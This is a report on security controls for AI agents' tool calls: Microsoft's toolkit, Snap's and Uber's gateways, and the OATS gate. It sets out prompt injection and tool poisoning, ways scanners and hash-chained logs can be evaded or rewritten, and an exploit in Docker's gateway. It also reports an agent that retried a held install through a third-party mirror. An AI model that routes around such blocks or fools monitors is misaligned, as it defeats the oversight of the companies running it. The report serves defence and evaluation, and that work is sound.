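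A blocked agent also needs guidance on what to do next. Sapien returns the failed check and its code. *MENTOR* (2026), which expresses rules about order in temporal logic, names a call the agent should make first. It can also set obligations the agent must meet before declaring the task finished.

Sapien assumes that every tool behaves as its documentation describes, but the altered tools in *MalTool* do not. If a currency converter secretly sends its arguments to an attacker, the transfer happens inside a single permitted call. A rule about sequences of calls can stop it only if earlier evidence has shown that the converter sends data outside.

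## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit: a policy check before every call

ToolGuardian and Sapien are research systems, but a company can also install a ready-made program to check tool calls. Microsoft (2026) released one, the Agent Governance Toolkit, as free, open-source software on 2 April. It sits between an agent and its tools and applies written rules before every call, instead of asking a language model to judge each one. In May it was still a public preview, so its features could change.

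### One call through the toolkit

Suppose the accounts agent wants to check a supplier's bank details with an outside service.

1. **Scan the definition.** Before the model sees the service's tools, a scanner searches their definitions for hidden instructions and for names that imitate other tools. It also compares each definition with a fingerprint, a kind of hash, from the day the company registered the tool.
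2. **Evaluate the policy.** The agent proposes a call to `check_bank_details` with a supplier number. The policy engine compares the call with the company's rules.
3. **Allow, refuse or ask.** An allowed call goes to the server, a refused call stops here, and some calls wait for a person's approval. If the engine hits an error, it refuses the call.
4. **Inspect the response.** Before the answer reaches the model, another scanner looks for instructions to the model, passwords and personal data. It can block the response or mask the secret.
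5. **Log the decision.** The toolkit records the tool, the arguments, the result, the time, the agent's identity and the decision, after masking any passwords and keys it recognises.

The fingerprint check in step 1 is a form of pinning. If a changed definition got past this check, as in Microsoft's invoice scenario, the log would contain the arguments, so an investigator could see which invoices had left the company. The scanners in steps 1 and 4 are weaker because they search for known patterns. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10* acknowledges that encoded, split or reworded instructions can get past them.

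Like Sapien, the toolkit's integration with the agent framework Strands can return guidance instead of just blocking a call, according to Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*.

### How a hash chain exposes edits

Someone who wants to hide a call might edit the log afterwards. To make such edits visible, the toolkit stores in each entry the hash of the entry before it, and calculates the entry's own hash from both its contents and that earlier hash:

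hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The hashes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_invoice`, allowed | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | `export_suppliers`, allowed | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | `check_bank_details`, allowed | 7be2 | d930 |

If someone changes "allowed" to "refused" in entry 2, its hash changes, say to 15f8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 7be2. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch. The person could also correct entry 3, but that would change entry 3's own hash, so they would have to rewrite every later entry too.

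Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) reports a median of 0.66 milliseconds to verify 100 entries, so recalculating a million would take roughly seven seconds. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid chain. A company can detect both changes by regularly copying the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators cannot change, because the altered chain will not contain the saved hash. The log has no entries for calls that never passed through the toolkit.

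The protection also depends on where the toolkit runs. According to Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, the policy engine and the agent share one process, so malicious code in that process could in principle alter the rules or the log. Microsoft recommends running each agent in its own container, an isolated environment. The container limits damage to other systems but does not separate the agent from its policy engine. Since May, companies have also been able to run the toolkit in a container beside the agent.

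### Writing a policy that refuses by default

The toolkit accepts policies written in YAML, Rego or Cedar. YAML is a plain-text format for structured settings that people can read without training. Rego comes from Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine, and suits rules that combine several facts, such as the agent's department and the owner of a record. Cedar, which Amazon developed, lets a program prove facts about a policy, such as that no contractor can ever approve a payment. The guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit* recommends YAML for simple rules, Rego for complex logic and Cedar for companies that must satisfy a regulator.

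None of these languages determines when an agent must request a policy decision. Microsoft has since added a module called Agent Control Specification, in which a company lists the points where the toolkit should evaluate policies. The same list works with different agent frameworks and policy engines.

This slightly simplified YAML policy lets the accounts agent use two tools:

```yaml
name: accounts-agent
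defaults:
  action: deny
rules:
  - name: routine-lookups
    condition:
      field: tool_name
      operator: in
      value: [find_invoice, check_bank_details]
    action: allow
```

- The agent calls `check_bank_details` for supplier S-2041. The tool's name is on the list, so the engine allows the call.
- The agent calls `export_suppliers`. No rule matches, so the default applies and the engine refuses the call.

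Because the policy refuses tools by default, whoever wrote it did not need to know that `export_suppliers` existed. With a default of `allow`, they would have had to predict every dangerous tool and forbid it by name. Microsoft's introductory Python example uses that default and forbids only `execute_code` and `delete_file`, so it would allow a tool called `remove_file`. But when the default is to refuse, someone must add a rule for each new tool before an agent can use it.

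A company can also end up with the permissive default by accident. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* describes a developer who installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policy files. The toolkit then allows every call, while its dashboard shows the agent as "governed". A strict mode avoids this by refusing anything that no rule allows.

To stop the thirty invoices from being sent, the policy would need another rule on arguments. It could refuse any call to the bank-details service whose arguments contain "INV-", the start of the company's invoice numbers. This would stop a call that copied the invoices word for word, but not one that summarized them without the numbers.

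### What Microsoft's own figures can support

Microsoft promotes the toolkit with a test of 60 prompts in four groups of 15. The first group contained direct orders to do damage, such as deleting a database table. The second contained jailbreaks, which try to get a model to ignore its rules, and the third contained requests that claimed false authority, such as one supposedly from the chief technology officer. The fourth contained legitimate requests to read data. When the model's only protection was an instruction to avoid destructive actions, 12 of the 45 harmful requests (26.67%) succeeded. None succeeded with the toolkit, and neither approach refused a legitimate request.

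But the test probably did not use a real model. Microsoft's *Benchmark* describes the unprotected agent as a program that "simulates an LLM" and gives its average response time as 0.02 milliseconds. Microsoft estimates that a call to a real model takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds. The 26.67% therefore seems to reflect how someone programmed the simulation and is poor evidence of how often models break their instructions. Anthropic's review of Claude's actions on real websites is better evidence that models sometimes work around restrictions.

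The toolkit scored perfectly because its rules allowed nothing but read-only database queries and access to files in one folder, and all the legitimate requests were for reading. A program with those rules will refuse a deletion however persuasive the prompt is. The test shows that the toolkit enforced its rules as written, and anyone can repeat it because Microsoft published the prompts. But the result is weak evidence of how often the rules would obstruct ordinary work. Even if the 15 legitimate requests had been a random sample, zero wrong refusals would be compatible with a true wrong-refusal rate of up to 18%.

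The speed figures are more convincing, because they measure something simple on real code. Microsoft ran each operation at least 1,000 times on one PC:

| Operation | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with 10 rules | 0.006 ms | 0.009 ms |
| Policy with 100 rules | 0.019 ms | 0.063 ms |
| All checks and the log entry | 0.069 ms | 0.416 ms |

Writing the log entry takes about two thirds of the median total time. The test did not involve a network. When agents on different machines exchange messages, the checks add 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly from identity verification and network delay. That is still short compared with a model call.

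### Ten risks and two sets of ratings

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, or OWASP, publishes lists of common security risks. Its list for MCP is still in beta. Microsoft has rated the toolkit against each risk, once for the whole toolkit and once for the packages in each of five programming languages:

| Risk | Main control in the toolkit | Whole toolkit | Language packages |
|---|---|---|---|
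| 1. Leaked keys and tokens | Masks secrets in responses and logs | Partial | Mixed |
| 2. Permissions that grow over time | List of permitted tools | Covered | Strong |
| 3. Tool poisoning | Scans and fingerprints definitions | Covered | Strong |
| 4. Tampered software components | Inventory of components, signed messages | Covered | Partial |
| 5. Command injection | Blocks suspicious characters in arguments | Covered | Partial |
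| 6. Prompt injection | Searches for known patterns | Partial | Partial |
| 7. Weak authentication and authorisation | Short-lived tokens tied to an agent's identity | Covered | Strong |
| 8. Missing logs | Hash-chained log | Covered | Strong |
| 9. Unapproved servers | Proxy that connects only to registered servers | Partial | Partial |
| 10. Data shared between tasks or users | Separate memory for each agent | Covered | Mostly partial |

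Microsoft counts seven risks as fully covered, but only four have strong coverage in all five languages. It says the ratings for the whole toolkit include proxies and other services outside the language packages. The last column is therefore the relevant one for a company that installs only the Python package.

Microsoft assigned both sets of ratings itself, and they show that a control exists, not how well it works. For instance, the control for command injection blocks arguments containing a semicolon or a vertical bar, which attackers use to add a second command. If applied to a tool for sending email, it could presumably also block a harmless message containing a semicolon.

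### What it could not do in April

The toolkit checked each call separately when Microsoft described it in April. If a policy allowed an agent to read a database and to post on Slack, a workplace chat service, the agent could therefore post the customer list from the database in a public channel. ToolGuardian's rules on sequences of calls are designed for this kind of problem.

Such leaks can happen without an attacker. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 ordinary tasks in areas such as customer support and office work, and checked whether they shared data with the wrong people or shared more than necessary. No agent acted both correctly and safely in every task.

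Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that a policy should consider the agent's identity, its actions so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation. The toolkit's check on a single call leaves out the agent's earlier actions. As partial remedies, Microsoft suggests capping the number of calls, restricting where agents can send data, and blocking arguments that match certain patterns. A pattern can match card numbers fairly reliably, but it is harder to write one that matches a list of customers' names.

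The log recorded what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action had the intended effect. If a web service returned outdated data with a success code, the log entry would look normal.

### What changed by June

Microsoft's *Releases* lists frequent updates up to version 4.1.0 on 9 June. Human approval got its own workflow in late April. In May, the toolkit gained shared limits for all the agents in a workflow, and a procedure in which an agent declares its plan, gets approval and then has its actions compared with the plan. The June version added rules that depend on the time or the cost.

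Comparing an agent's actions with its declared plan could expose an agent that posts a customer list when it had declared only a database search. The comparison would not help if the approved plan included both steps. The release notes mention no general rule on the order of calls.

In its April post, Microsoft described four levels of privilege that restrict what an agent can do. According to the notes for version 3.6.0, released in May, these had been "stubs", or placeholders, and began to enforce real limits only in that version. Version 4.0.0 then closed several ways of bypassing authorisation. Companies that installed the toolkit in April had less protection than Microsoft's description suggested, which is a good reason to test each control with a call that it should refuse.

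Microsoft has since combined the toolkit with its other products. Microsoft's *MCP safety & evaluation with the Agent 365 CLI*, published in August, pairs it with a command-line program for evaluating MCP servers. In November the company introduced a hosted service that brings together runtime controls, adversarial testing and an overview of which agents have the required controls, according to Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*

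### Twenty-two tools and four functions

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) surveyed 22 products for running agents. They searched each product's public documentation for at least one mechanism for each of four functions: controlling a single agent, managing the interaction between agents, supporting human oversight, and operating many agents at once. A mechanism described in operational detail counted as full coverage, and one claimed with little detail counted as partial. Marketing claims that described no mechanism did not count.

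| Class of product | Single agent | Interaction between agents | Human oversight | Operating many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and gateways (6) | 4 full, 2 partial | 1 partial | 5 partial | 5 partial |
| Monitoring and evaluation (9) | 1 full, 5 partial | 2 partial | 1 full, 5 partial | 8 full, 1 partial |
| Frameworks for running agents and involving people (7) | 6 full, 1 partial | None | 7 full | 1 full, 5 partial |

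Nineteen of the 22 products do not cover the interaction between agents at all, and the other three cover every function at least partly. Covering this interaction includes, for example, detecting when one agent's error spreads to others through a shared memory. The classes of product also differ in their strengths. A company that buys a gateway and a monitoring product will probably get good control of single agents and good operational data, but weaker support for human oversight.

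The survey measures what companies document, which may be more or less than what their products do. No second coder checked the ratings. The standard is lenient, because a single well-described mechanism earns full coverage of a function. Even so, no product got full coverage for managing interaction, so the gap there is clear. Telukunta and colleagues accept that demand may be part of the reason, as few companies yet run large groups of agents.

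The Agent Governance Toolkit was not among the 22. Its policy checks, approval workflow and operational features would probably give it some coverage of three functions. Since May it has also applied limits across whole workflows, which might count towards the fourth, although a cap on total calls would not stop one agent from passing a poisoned document to another.

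## Snap's and Uber's gateways: identity and permission in large organisations

The sample policy for the accounts agent allows or denies the same actions no matter who is using the agent. In a large company, whether an action should be allowed often depends on the user. If one agent serves the whole staff and can read payroll data, the company has to stop most employees from using the agent to read that data. Snap's *MCP Gateway*, an account by engineers at the company behind Snapchat, describes a gateway that checks both the person and the agent.

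Snap's gateway provides access to more than 60 MCP servers with over 1,100 tools. In the week ending 11 October 2026, employees and Casper, Snap's in-house agent, made about 1.6 million tool calls through it. Automated programs make several million more calls a week, reaching roughly 10 million on Snap's chart.

### From local proxies to a central gateway

Snap first gave employees a proxy that ran on their own machines and could log in to internal services. Most MCP servers also had to run on those machines, each in its own container. This setup was enough for a demonstration in November 2025, in which a workflow took a ticket from the task tracker Jira and opened a pull request in about seven minutes. Engineers had previously copied the details across by hand.

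The arrangement became a burden once there were more than ten servers. Nobody wanted to run that many containers, logins to Jira and Slack expired about once a day, and people who rarely used a command line found the set-up difficult. Snap also expected to run agents in the cloud, where they could not depend on anybody's laptop. Snap chose Docker's MCP Enterprise Gateway instead of building a gateway from scratch. Docker built the core, and Snap added what it needed for identity, credentials and policy. In summer 2026, one team built a new MCP server and had it running on the gateway within a week.

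### When a service sees the wrong caller

Moving to a central gateway exposed a problem with identity. One of the first servers Snap tested worked on an engineer's machine, but the same call through the gateway failed as forbidden. The receiving service's logs listed the caller as the MCP server's own account, not the engineer. In another test, an agent opened a pull request for an engineer, and GitHub showed the agent's app as the author.

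Snap's internal services identify only the program that contacts them directly. If service A calls service B, which calls service C, C can identify B but not A. An agent adds another link to this chain. The last service must then either refuse everyone who uses the agent or give the agent's account enough access for all of them. The second choice would let employees use the agent to read things they aren't allowed to read themselves.

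Letting the agent use the person's own login causes the opposite problem. In an example from Cloudflare's *WriteGuard*, Joe's agent changed tickets that now need repair, and Joe closed other tickets by hand the same afternoon. The ticketing system records all the changes under Joe's name, and the network logs don't distinguish one agent session from another, so nobody can easily tell which changes to undo.

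### A token with two identities

Snap's solution is the Agent Attestation Token, a credential that identifies both the original requester and the agent making the call. Suppose an engineer asks Casper in Slack to update a Jira ticket:

1. Casper's service verifies Slack's signature on the message, a code that shows the message really came from Slack, and looks up who sent it.
2. The service obtains a token that names the engineer as the requester and Casper as the agent.
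3. Casper sends the tool call and the token to the gateway.
4. The gateway reads the token and asks an internal authorisation service whether to allow the call. For a restricted tool, the service must approve both the engineer and Casper.
5. The gateway forwards the call and the token to the MCP server. Because Jira is an outside product, the call then goes through a credential service, which adds the engineer's own Jira credentials. If the tool belonged to an internal service, the MCP server would pass the token on to that service instead.

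Snap lets only a few trusted services, including Casper, obtain a token on a user's behalf, and they must first check who that user is. Without this limit, any program could claim to act for the finance director. The limit also makes those services attractive targets. An attacker who took over the check in step 1 could send the gateway a valid token that names the wrong person as the requester, and every later check would use that person's permissions.

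The requester can also be another agent. But as Snap describes it, the token can identify only two parties. If a person's agent handed part of a job to a second agent, the token would presumably identify the person and the second agent, but not the first agent. An investigator would then need other records to tell whether the first agent had caused a mistake.

### One refusal in each direction

Under the double check, an agent acting for someone can use a restricted tool only if both the agent and that person have access to it. In this invented example, Ben works in marketing, Ana works in payroll, and the agent, Casper, has permission to read salary records but not to delete them.

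| Request to Casper | Person allowed? | Casper allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for a colleague's salary | No | Yes | Refused |
| Ana asks for the same salary | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Ana asks it to delete a duplicate record | Yes | No | Refused |

If the gateway checked only Casper's permissions, Ben would see the salary. If it checked only Ana's, Casper could delete any record that Ana could, even if it had misread a request or was following instructions hidden in a document. Ana can still delete the duplicate by hand.

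The rule is harder to apply when several people share a session. Snap's *Casper* explains that users can bring the agent into an existing Slack thread and add a colleague to help steer it. The session runs under an identity derived from its owner's. If Ana owned a session and added Ben, Casper might show him a salary it had fetched with Ana's access, unless Snap also checks what each collaborator may see.

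Many calls have no person behind them for the gateway to check. Snap's teams can set Casper to run at fixed times or whenever someone posts in a channel, and these automated agents use their own machine identities. Based on the volumes on Snap's chart, people and Casper account for about 14% of the gateway's traffic. Most of the rest comes from program accounts, so the safety of that traffic depends mainly on which tools each account may use.

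### Who grants write access

Every registered agent at Snap starts with a set of read-only permissions and needs a grant for anything more. Snap requires approval from both the agent's team and the tool's owner before an agent can use a destructive tool. The agent's team should know why the agent needs the tool and how reliably the agent follows instructions, while the tool's owner knows how much damage a wrong call could do.

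Casper also needs a server owner's consent before it can use that server on people's behalf. Once the owner opts in, nobody has to write separate integration code for each agent, which probably helps explain how a team could connect a new server and get Casper access within a week.

Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting records, but not from revealing them. An agent that can read a confidential document could put its contents in a Slack reply. Permission also covers calls the agent has not yet made, so even if two careful teams approve a tool for closing duplicate tickets, the agent could later use it on tickets that are not duplicates.

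### Where the credentials are kept

At Snap, the credentials for outside products are mostly OAuth tokens, which let a program act in a user's account without knowing the password. Snap's security team extended an existing system, the Auth Translation Service, to manage them. The service already handled OAuth connections and renewed tokens. Employees log in once, and it renews their access where the outside provider allows it. Snap had first considered storing the credentials in the gateway or in its general store of secrets.

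Neither the gateway nor the MCP servers behind it store these credentials, so someone who broke into an MCP server would not find everyone's Jira tokens there. The credential service does hold them, so Snap has moved the risk to a system that its security specialists run.

The Casper process that edits files and runs commands has no source-control credentials. To fetch code or open a pull request, it sends a request to a separate controller, which checks the request against the session's identity. Malicious code in a repository could not steal a GitHub key from Casper's sandbox, but it might still trick the agent into requesting something that the session is allowed to do. When an engineer starts the work, the pull request is now in the engineer's name, with Casper as co-author.

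The gateway records tool calls, authorisations and denials. With both identities in the record, an investigator in Joe's situation could tell the agent's calls from the person's. To find out which data the agent sent, the investigator would also need the calls' arguments, which OpenTelemetry's default record omits.

### How Uber registers and runs tools

Uber's gateway is larger, with over 800 MCP servers and more than 5,000 tools. Writing an MCP server by hand for each of Uber's thousands of internal services would take years of engineers' time. The company therefore generates most of the material automatically and divides the gateway into a registry and a proxy that carries out the calls.

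A program called AutoCrawler fills the registry. On a fixed schedule, it checks for new and changed services by scanning the files in which Uber's developers define their services' functions and parameters. It turns these functions into tools and registers them as disabled. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, a report on a talk by two of Uber's managers, a language model writes the tool descriptions. Each service's owner can correct the descriptions and decides which tools to expose. Changes go through security scanning before they take effect.

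When an agent calls an enabled tool, the proxy translates the MCP request into the format that the service already uses, then translates the answer back, so the service needs no changes. Uber separates registration from execution so that it can list a service's functions without letting agents run them. This matters when a program can register tools faster than their owners can review them.

| | Snap | Uber |
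|---|---|---|
| MCP servers | More than 60 | More than 800 |
| Tools | More than 1,100 | More than 5,000 |
| Before an agent uses a new tool | The server's owner opts in to Casper | The service's owner enables the tool |
| Dangerous changes | Two teams approve the agent's access | The gateway blocks writes to critical services |
| Outside products | A separate service adds the user's credentials | Uber applies stricter checks than to internal servers |

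Uber's default blocks all agents from using a newly found tool, while Snap's blocks a new agent from using tools that make changes. A company could use both, since they protect against different mistakes.

Uber's engineers can also narrow an agent's access when they build it, by choosing individual tools from a server and fixing the values of some parameters. Uber introduced fixed values so that the model would not have to guess them, but they can also limit harm. If a tool's `environment` parameter is fixed to `test`, the agent cannot change live data through that tool, as long as the gateway or the server enforces the setting.

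### Redaction and gradual discovery

Uber sends tool responses through a program that removes personal information. If an agent were investigating a delayed delivery, the program might remove the customer's telephone number but leave the times and the order's status. The model would not receive the number, so it could not repeat it in a later tool call.

Redacting personal details works best when the agent does not need them. An agent that has to phone the customer needs either an exception or a tool that places the call without revealing the number. Redaction would also do little in Microsoft's invoice scenario, because the amounts and payment terms on an invoice are confidential but not personal.

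If a typical definition took 200 tokens, a catalogue of 5,000 tools would fill a million tokens of the model's context before the user had asked for anything. Uber's managers described a search tool, then still in development, that would find and load other tools when an agent needed them. Loading ten definitions of that size at a time would take 2,000 tokens. InfoQ's *Uber Builds MCP Gateway to Govern Access to 800+ Servers* (2026) reports that the gateway now offers this kind of gradual discovery through a component called Omni MCP.

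With gradual discovery, the model also reads fewer tool descriptions written by strangers during a task. But an agent may still try to call a tool that is missing from the search results, because it learned the tool's name from a document or an earlier session, so the gateway still has to check the call. Search also gives descriptions more influence, because a badly described tool may never appear. Uber planned to add measures of quality and reliability to the registry, which would let agents and engineers choose a server on more than its description.

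### Calls that bypass the gateway

A gateway can block only the calls that reach it. Uber's coding agents can add both local and remote MCP servers through a command-line program, and calls to a local server don't have to cross the company's network. An agent with a terminal may not need MCP at all, since it can often contact a web service with one command.

Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server in its organisation behind its gateway, with "no direct calls". It also watches for servers that contact the internet when they should not, and uses network rules to restrict where they can connect. A company can make its internal services reject agent requests that do not come through the gateway. Snap's credential service helps in a similar way, because an agent that contacts Jira directly will not have the user's token. Neither measure covers a program that runs on an engineer's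 machine and reads files there.

Other harmful calls pass through the gateway with valid permissions. Suppose an engineer asks Casper to tidy up a project's tickets, and one ticket contains a stranger's instruction to close all the others. If Casper follows it, the double check allows every call because the engineer and Casper both have permission to close tickets. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues for layers of protection beyond the gateway, including controls on how tools run, on outbound connections and on the meaning of what passes between agent and tool.

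### One path for every call

When all tools share one gateway, an outage can stop all of them. At Snap's October volume, a one-hour outage would interrupt an average of about 9,500 calls by people and Casper, plus the automated traffic. *How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026) describes another central gateway, so DoorDash shares this dependence with Snap and Uber.

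A call from Casper to Jira succeeds only if the gateway, the authorisation service, the credential service, the MCP server and Jira itself are all working. If each worked 99.9% of the time and they failed independently, all five would be working 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵). Calls would then fail for about 50 minutes a week, compared with ten minutes if they depended on a single component. Running several copies of the gateway would reduce the risk, though a bad update could still disable every copy.

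Agents may also handle such an outage badly, as they did when MCP-Injector disabled every tool at once. The gateway's operators must choose between refusing calls while the authorisation service is unavailable, which stops work, and allowing them without the company's checks when something has already gone wrong.

### A flaw in Docker's gateway

A gateway needs wide access, so a flaw in it can do more damage than a flaw in one tool. Docker disclosed such a flaw, with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10, on 16 June 2026 in an advisory reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Argument injection via OCI image label YAML in Docker MCP Gateway* (2026).

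Docker's gateway starts each MCP server in an isolated container, which it builds from an image, a package with the server's files. The image's author can attach a label that describes the server. The attack used this label:

1. The attacker publishes an image whose label contains container settings as well as a description.
2. A user tells the gateway to use the image, or the user's catalogue imports its details.
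3. The gateway copies all the fields from the label into its own record of the server. This record also determines which folders the container can open and which user account it runs under.
4. The gateway adds those settings to the command that starts the container, without checking where they came from.
5. The container starts with full administrator rights and access to the host's entire file system, so the attacker can run any program on the machine.

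Docker's gateway applied a safeguard that stops programs from gaining extra privileges inside a container, but this did not help because the attacker's container had those privileges from the start. The flaw affected versions from 0.21.0 until the fix in 0.42.2, which makes the gateway take only descriptive fields from the label.

The timeline in Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) shows that Docker learned of the problem on 20 May, 27 days before it published its advisory. An attacker had to get someone to use a malicious image, so the flaw did not automatically expose every installation. Docker's advisory covers its `docker/mcp-gateway` package and does not mention the enterprise product that Snap uses.

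GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes an earlier flaw that let a malicious page or advertisement, merely by being loaded, use the victim's browser to operate the tools behind Docker's gateway. The flaw affected the two modes that accept connections over HTTP, but not the default mode. Companies therefore have to scan and update a gateway as they would any other tool, and give it no more access to the host than it needs.

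### Counting what a gateway prevents

Snap's and Uber's figures for servers, tools and calls show that central gateways can work at this scale. Neither company publishes how often its gateway stops harmful calls, and the figures don't show how often the gateways obstruct legitimate work.

Refusals would need to be reviewed as well as counted, because the first one in Snap's account stopped an engineer who should have had access. If Snap's gateway refused one in a thousand calls from people and Casper, there would be about 1,600 refusals a week. Snap could estimate the share of wrongful refusals to within about seven percentage points by reviewing a random 200 of them.

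Harmful calls that the gateway allowed would be harder to find, because they are probably rare among millions of ordinary ones. Testers could instead send calls that the gateway ought to refuse, such as Ben's request to see a salary, and count how many succeed. They would also need to try to reach the same data without going through the gateway.

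## OATS: a clean scan is not a permission

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) reports how often the Open Agent Trust System (OATS) stopped forbidden actions. OATS is a gate that checks the commands of an agent on one computer, and it is much smaller than Snap's or Uber's gate. Taneja and Weber both work for Pheo, which develops and sells OATS, and they tested no competing product.

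OATS argues that a scan for malice cannot settle what an agent is permitted to do. A registry such as ClawHub scans a skill before publication to check whether it is malicious, and the result is the same for everyone who downloads it. But each organisation has to decide whether an agent may take a particular action on its own machines, and a two-person startup may allow an action that a bank forbids.

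### An ordinary installer

Taneja and Weber's main example comes from oomol, a software company whose skills tell the agent to run a command of this form:

```
curl -fsSL [address of install.sh] | bash
```

The program `curl` downloads a file, and the vertical bar passes it straight to `bash`, which runs it. ClawHub's scanners and its judge rate the skill clean. Taneja and Weber think this rating is right, because the skill is a normal installer from a real company and the documentation describes it correctly. But nobody at the agent's company has read the script, and the vendor can replace the file at any time. Many organisations would therefore not let an agent run it unattended, whoever published it.

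To support this, they cite two published sets of security controls. *Allowlist Authorized Scripts*, a safeguard from the Center for Internet Security (CIS), requires technical controls that let only authorised scripts run. Control CM-11 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires organisations to set and enforce a policy on the software that users install.

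Taneja and Weber say the installer is "named as prohibited by" both controls, which is too strong, because a company could authorise oomol's script and still comply with both. CIS assigns its safeguard only to the most demanding of its three implementation groups. NIST leaves the content of the policy to each organisation, and mentions software of unknown pedigree only in the discussion below the control.

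How the controls apply to agents is also unsettled. NIST plans guidance for agents, but by October 2026 its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, offered only an outline for predictive AI. ("Super Intelligence" has been the US government's term for AI since September.) It is plausible that many organisations forbid this kind of command, but this is an assumption, since Taneja and Weber did not survey any.

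### Sorting a command into one of 33 classes

OATS acts after the agent has chosen a command and before the command runs. It doesn't use a language model for the decision.

1. The gate reads the text of the command. It ignores the skill's documentation, so a reassuring description cannot influence the result.
2. It compares the command with patterns for its classes, such as running remote code, reading credentials, destroying data or editing tests. A suspicious word counts only where it would have an effect, so a web address in a comment should not trigger the pattern for remote code.
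3. If several classes match, the gate chooses the most severe. If none matches, it uses a general class called shell execution.
4. It looks up the agent's record for that class on that resource, such as one code repository, and then allows the command, holds it for a person's approval or blocks it.

With protection turned on, the gate blocks installers like oomol's. According to Pheo, it also holds a command that prints the user's cloud credentials and, the first time, an ordinary `npm install typescript`. For 20 of the 33 classes, the gate stops requiring approval after enough approvals in a row, and one rejection resets the count to zero. The other 13 never become automatic, however good the record, because their actions can't be undone.

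Each check delays the command by a median of 67.6 milliseconds. Almost all of that is spent starting a new process, and the sorting takes about a millisecond at most. The total delay is about a thousand times that of Microsoft's toolkit, but still short compared with a call to a model. The records are a bigger problem. Each check adds about 12 kilobytes to them, and in one store the speed fell from about 67 checks a second to under 20 over the first 15,000 checks.

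The gate also runs on the same machine as the agent, and an agent with command-line access could edit the settings that turn the gate on. A signed hash chain protects the log but cannot prevent that edit.

### 705 clean skills

Taneja and Weber first ran the gate's classifier over 66,192 skills from the ClawHub dataset that Koc and colleagues published. They fed it only the code blocks in each skill's documentation and executed nothing. All three scanners and the judge had rated 29,257 of the skills clean. In 705 of these, or 2.4%, the documentation told the agent to take an action in a class that never becomes automatic. In 658 of the 705, that action was fetching and running remote code.

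One publisher, oomol, accounts for 506 of the 705 skills because it repeats the same installer line across its catalogue. The other 199 come from 134 publishers, most of whom contributed one each, so the practice is still fairly widespread.

Of 100 skills checked by hand from the 705, 92 contained the instruction (95% interval 84.8% to 96.5%). Most of the other eight had commands that downloaded data and only reformatted it. None of the 92 showed signs of malicious intent. This is reasonable evidence that the scanners did not miss many attacks, but only one person did the checking, and reading documented commands is a poor way to find a careful attacker. Xiong and Zhang's reviewers also found concerns in many skills that no scanner had flagged.

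Taneja and Weber also note that instructions to run remote code are slightly more common among the clean skills (2.25%) than in the whole collection (1.73%). They take this as a sign that the classifier measures something other than malice. But the result depends on oomol's 506 skills. Without them, the rate among clean skills falls to about 0.5%, compared with about 1.3% among skills that at least one scanner or the judge did not mark clean (some of which may also be oomol's). Malice and instructions to run remote code may therefore be related. They are still distinct whatever the rates, because the installer shows that an action can be both harmless and forbidden.

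### The commands an agent actually runs

The second measurement compared documentation with behaviour. Taneja and Weber had Claude Sonnet 5 follow the instructions of 40 clean skills, each from a different publisher, in isolated containers. They chose skills whose documentation contained at least one command in a class more specific than shell execution. One run crashed, and the agent issued 144 commands across the other 39.

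| Command issued by the agent | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appears word for word in the documentation | 2 | 1.4% |
| Differs in wording, but its class appears in the documentation | 92 | 63.9% |
| Belongs to a class that appears in no code block | 50 | 34.7% |

The agent added options, redirected output, split one step into three and attached checks to an installation. A company that allowed only the documented commands would have blocked almost everything. Pinning is limited for the same reason. A hash can show that a skill's text is unchanged, but the text does not determine the commands an agent derives from it.

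The 34.7% is less alarming than it looks. All 50 commands fell into the general shell class, which covers any command that matches no other pattern, and they came from only 14 of the skills. If a skill documents only an installer, a harmless version check could count as unanticipated. In this sample, the agent never produced a more severe class of command than the documentation contained, so anyone who read it would have had warning of the dangerous classes.

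Reading a skill can also turn up problems that may have no effect when it runs. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (2026) gives the example of documentation that names two versions of the same software library.

### Twenty-three forbidden actions

For the third measurement, Taneja and Weber selected 54 clean skills, again one per publisher, whose documentation included an action that the gate never lets an agent take unattended. They told Claude Sonnet 5 to install each skill and confirm that it worked, and gave it up to four turns. One skill produced no commands. With 23 of the other 53 (43%), the agent attempted such an action, nearly always fetching and running remote code. The gate blocked the command or held it for approval every time.

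In one case, the registry's judge had cleared a drawing skill with high confidence. The agent first tried to install it in the ordinary way, and the gate held the attempt for routine review. The documentation was the same on the second attempt, but the agent went through a third-party mirror, and the gate blocked the install as remote code.

The 43% figure has a wide 95% interval, from 30% to 58%, and depends on the set-up. An earlier run found only four such skills out of 54, probably because the agent could not execute anything and never installed the skill.

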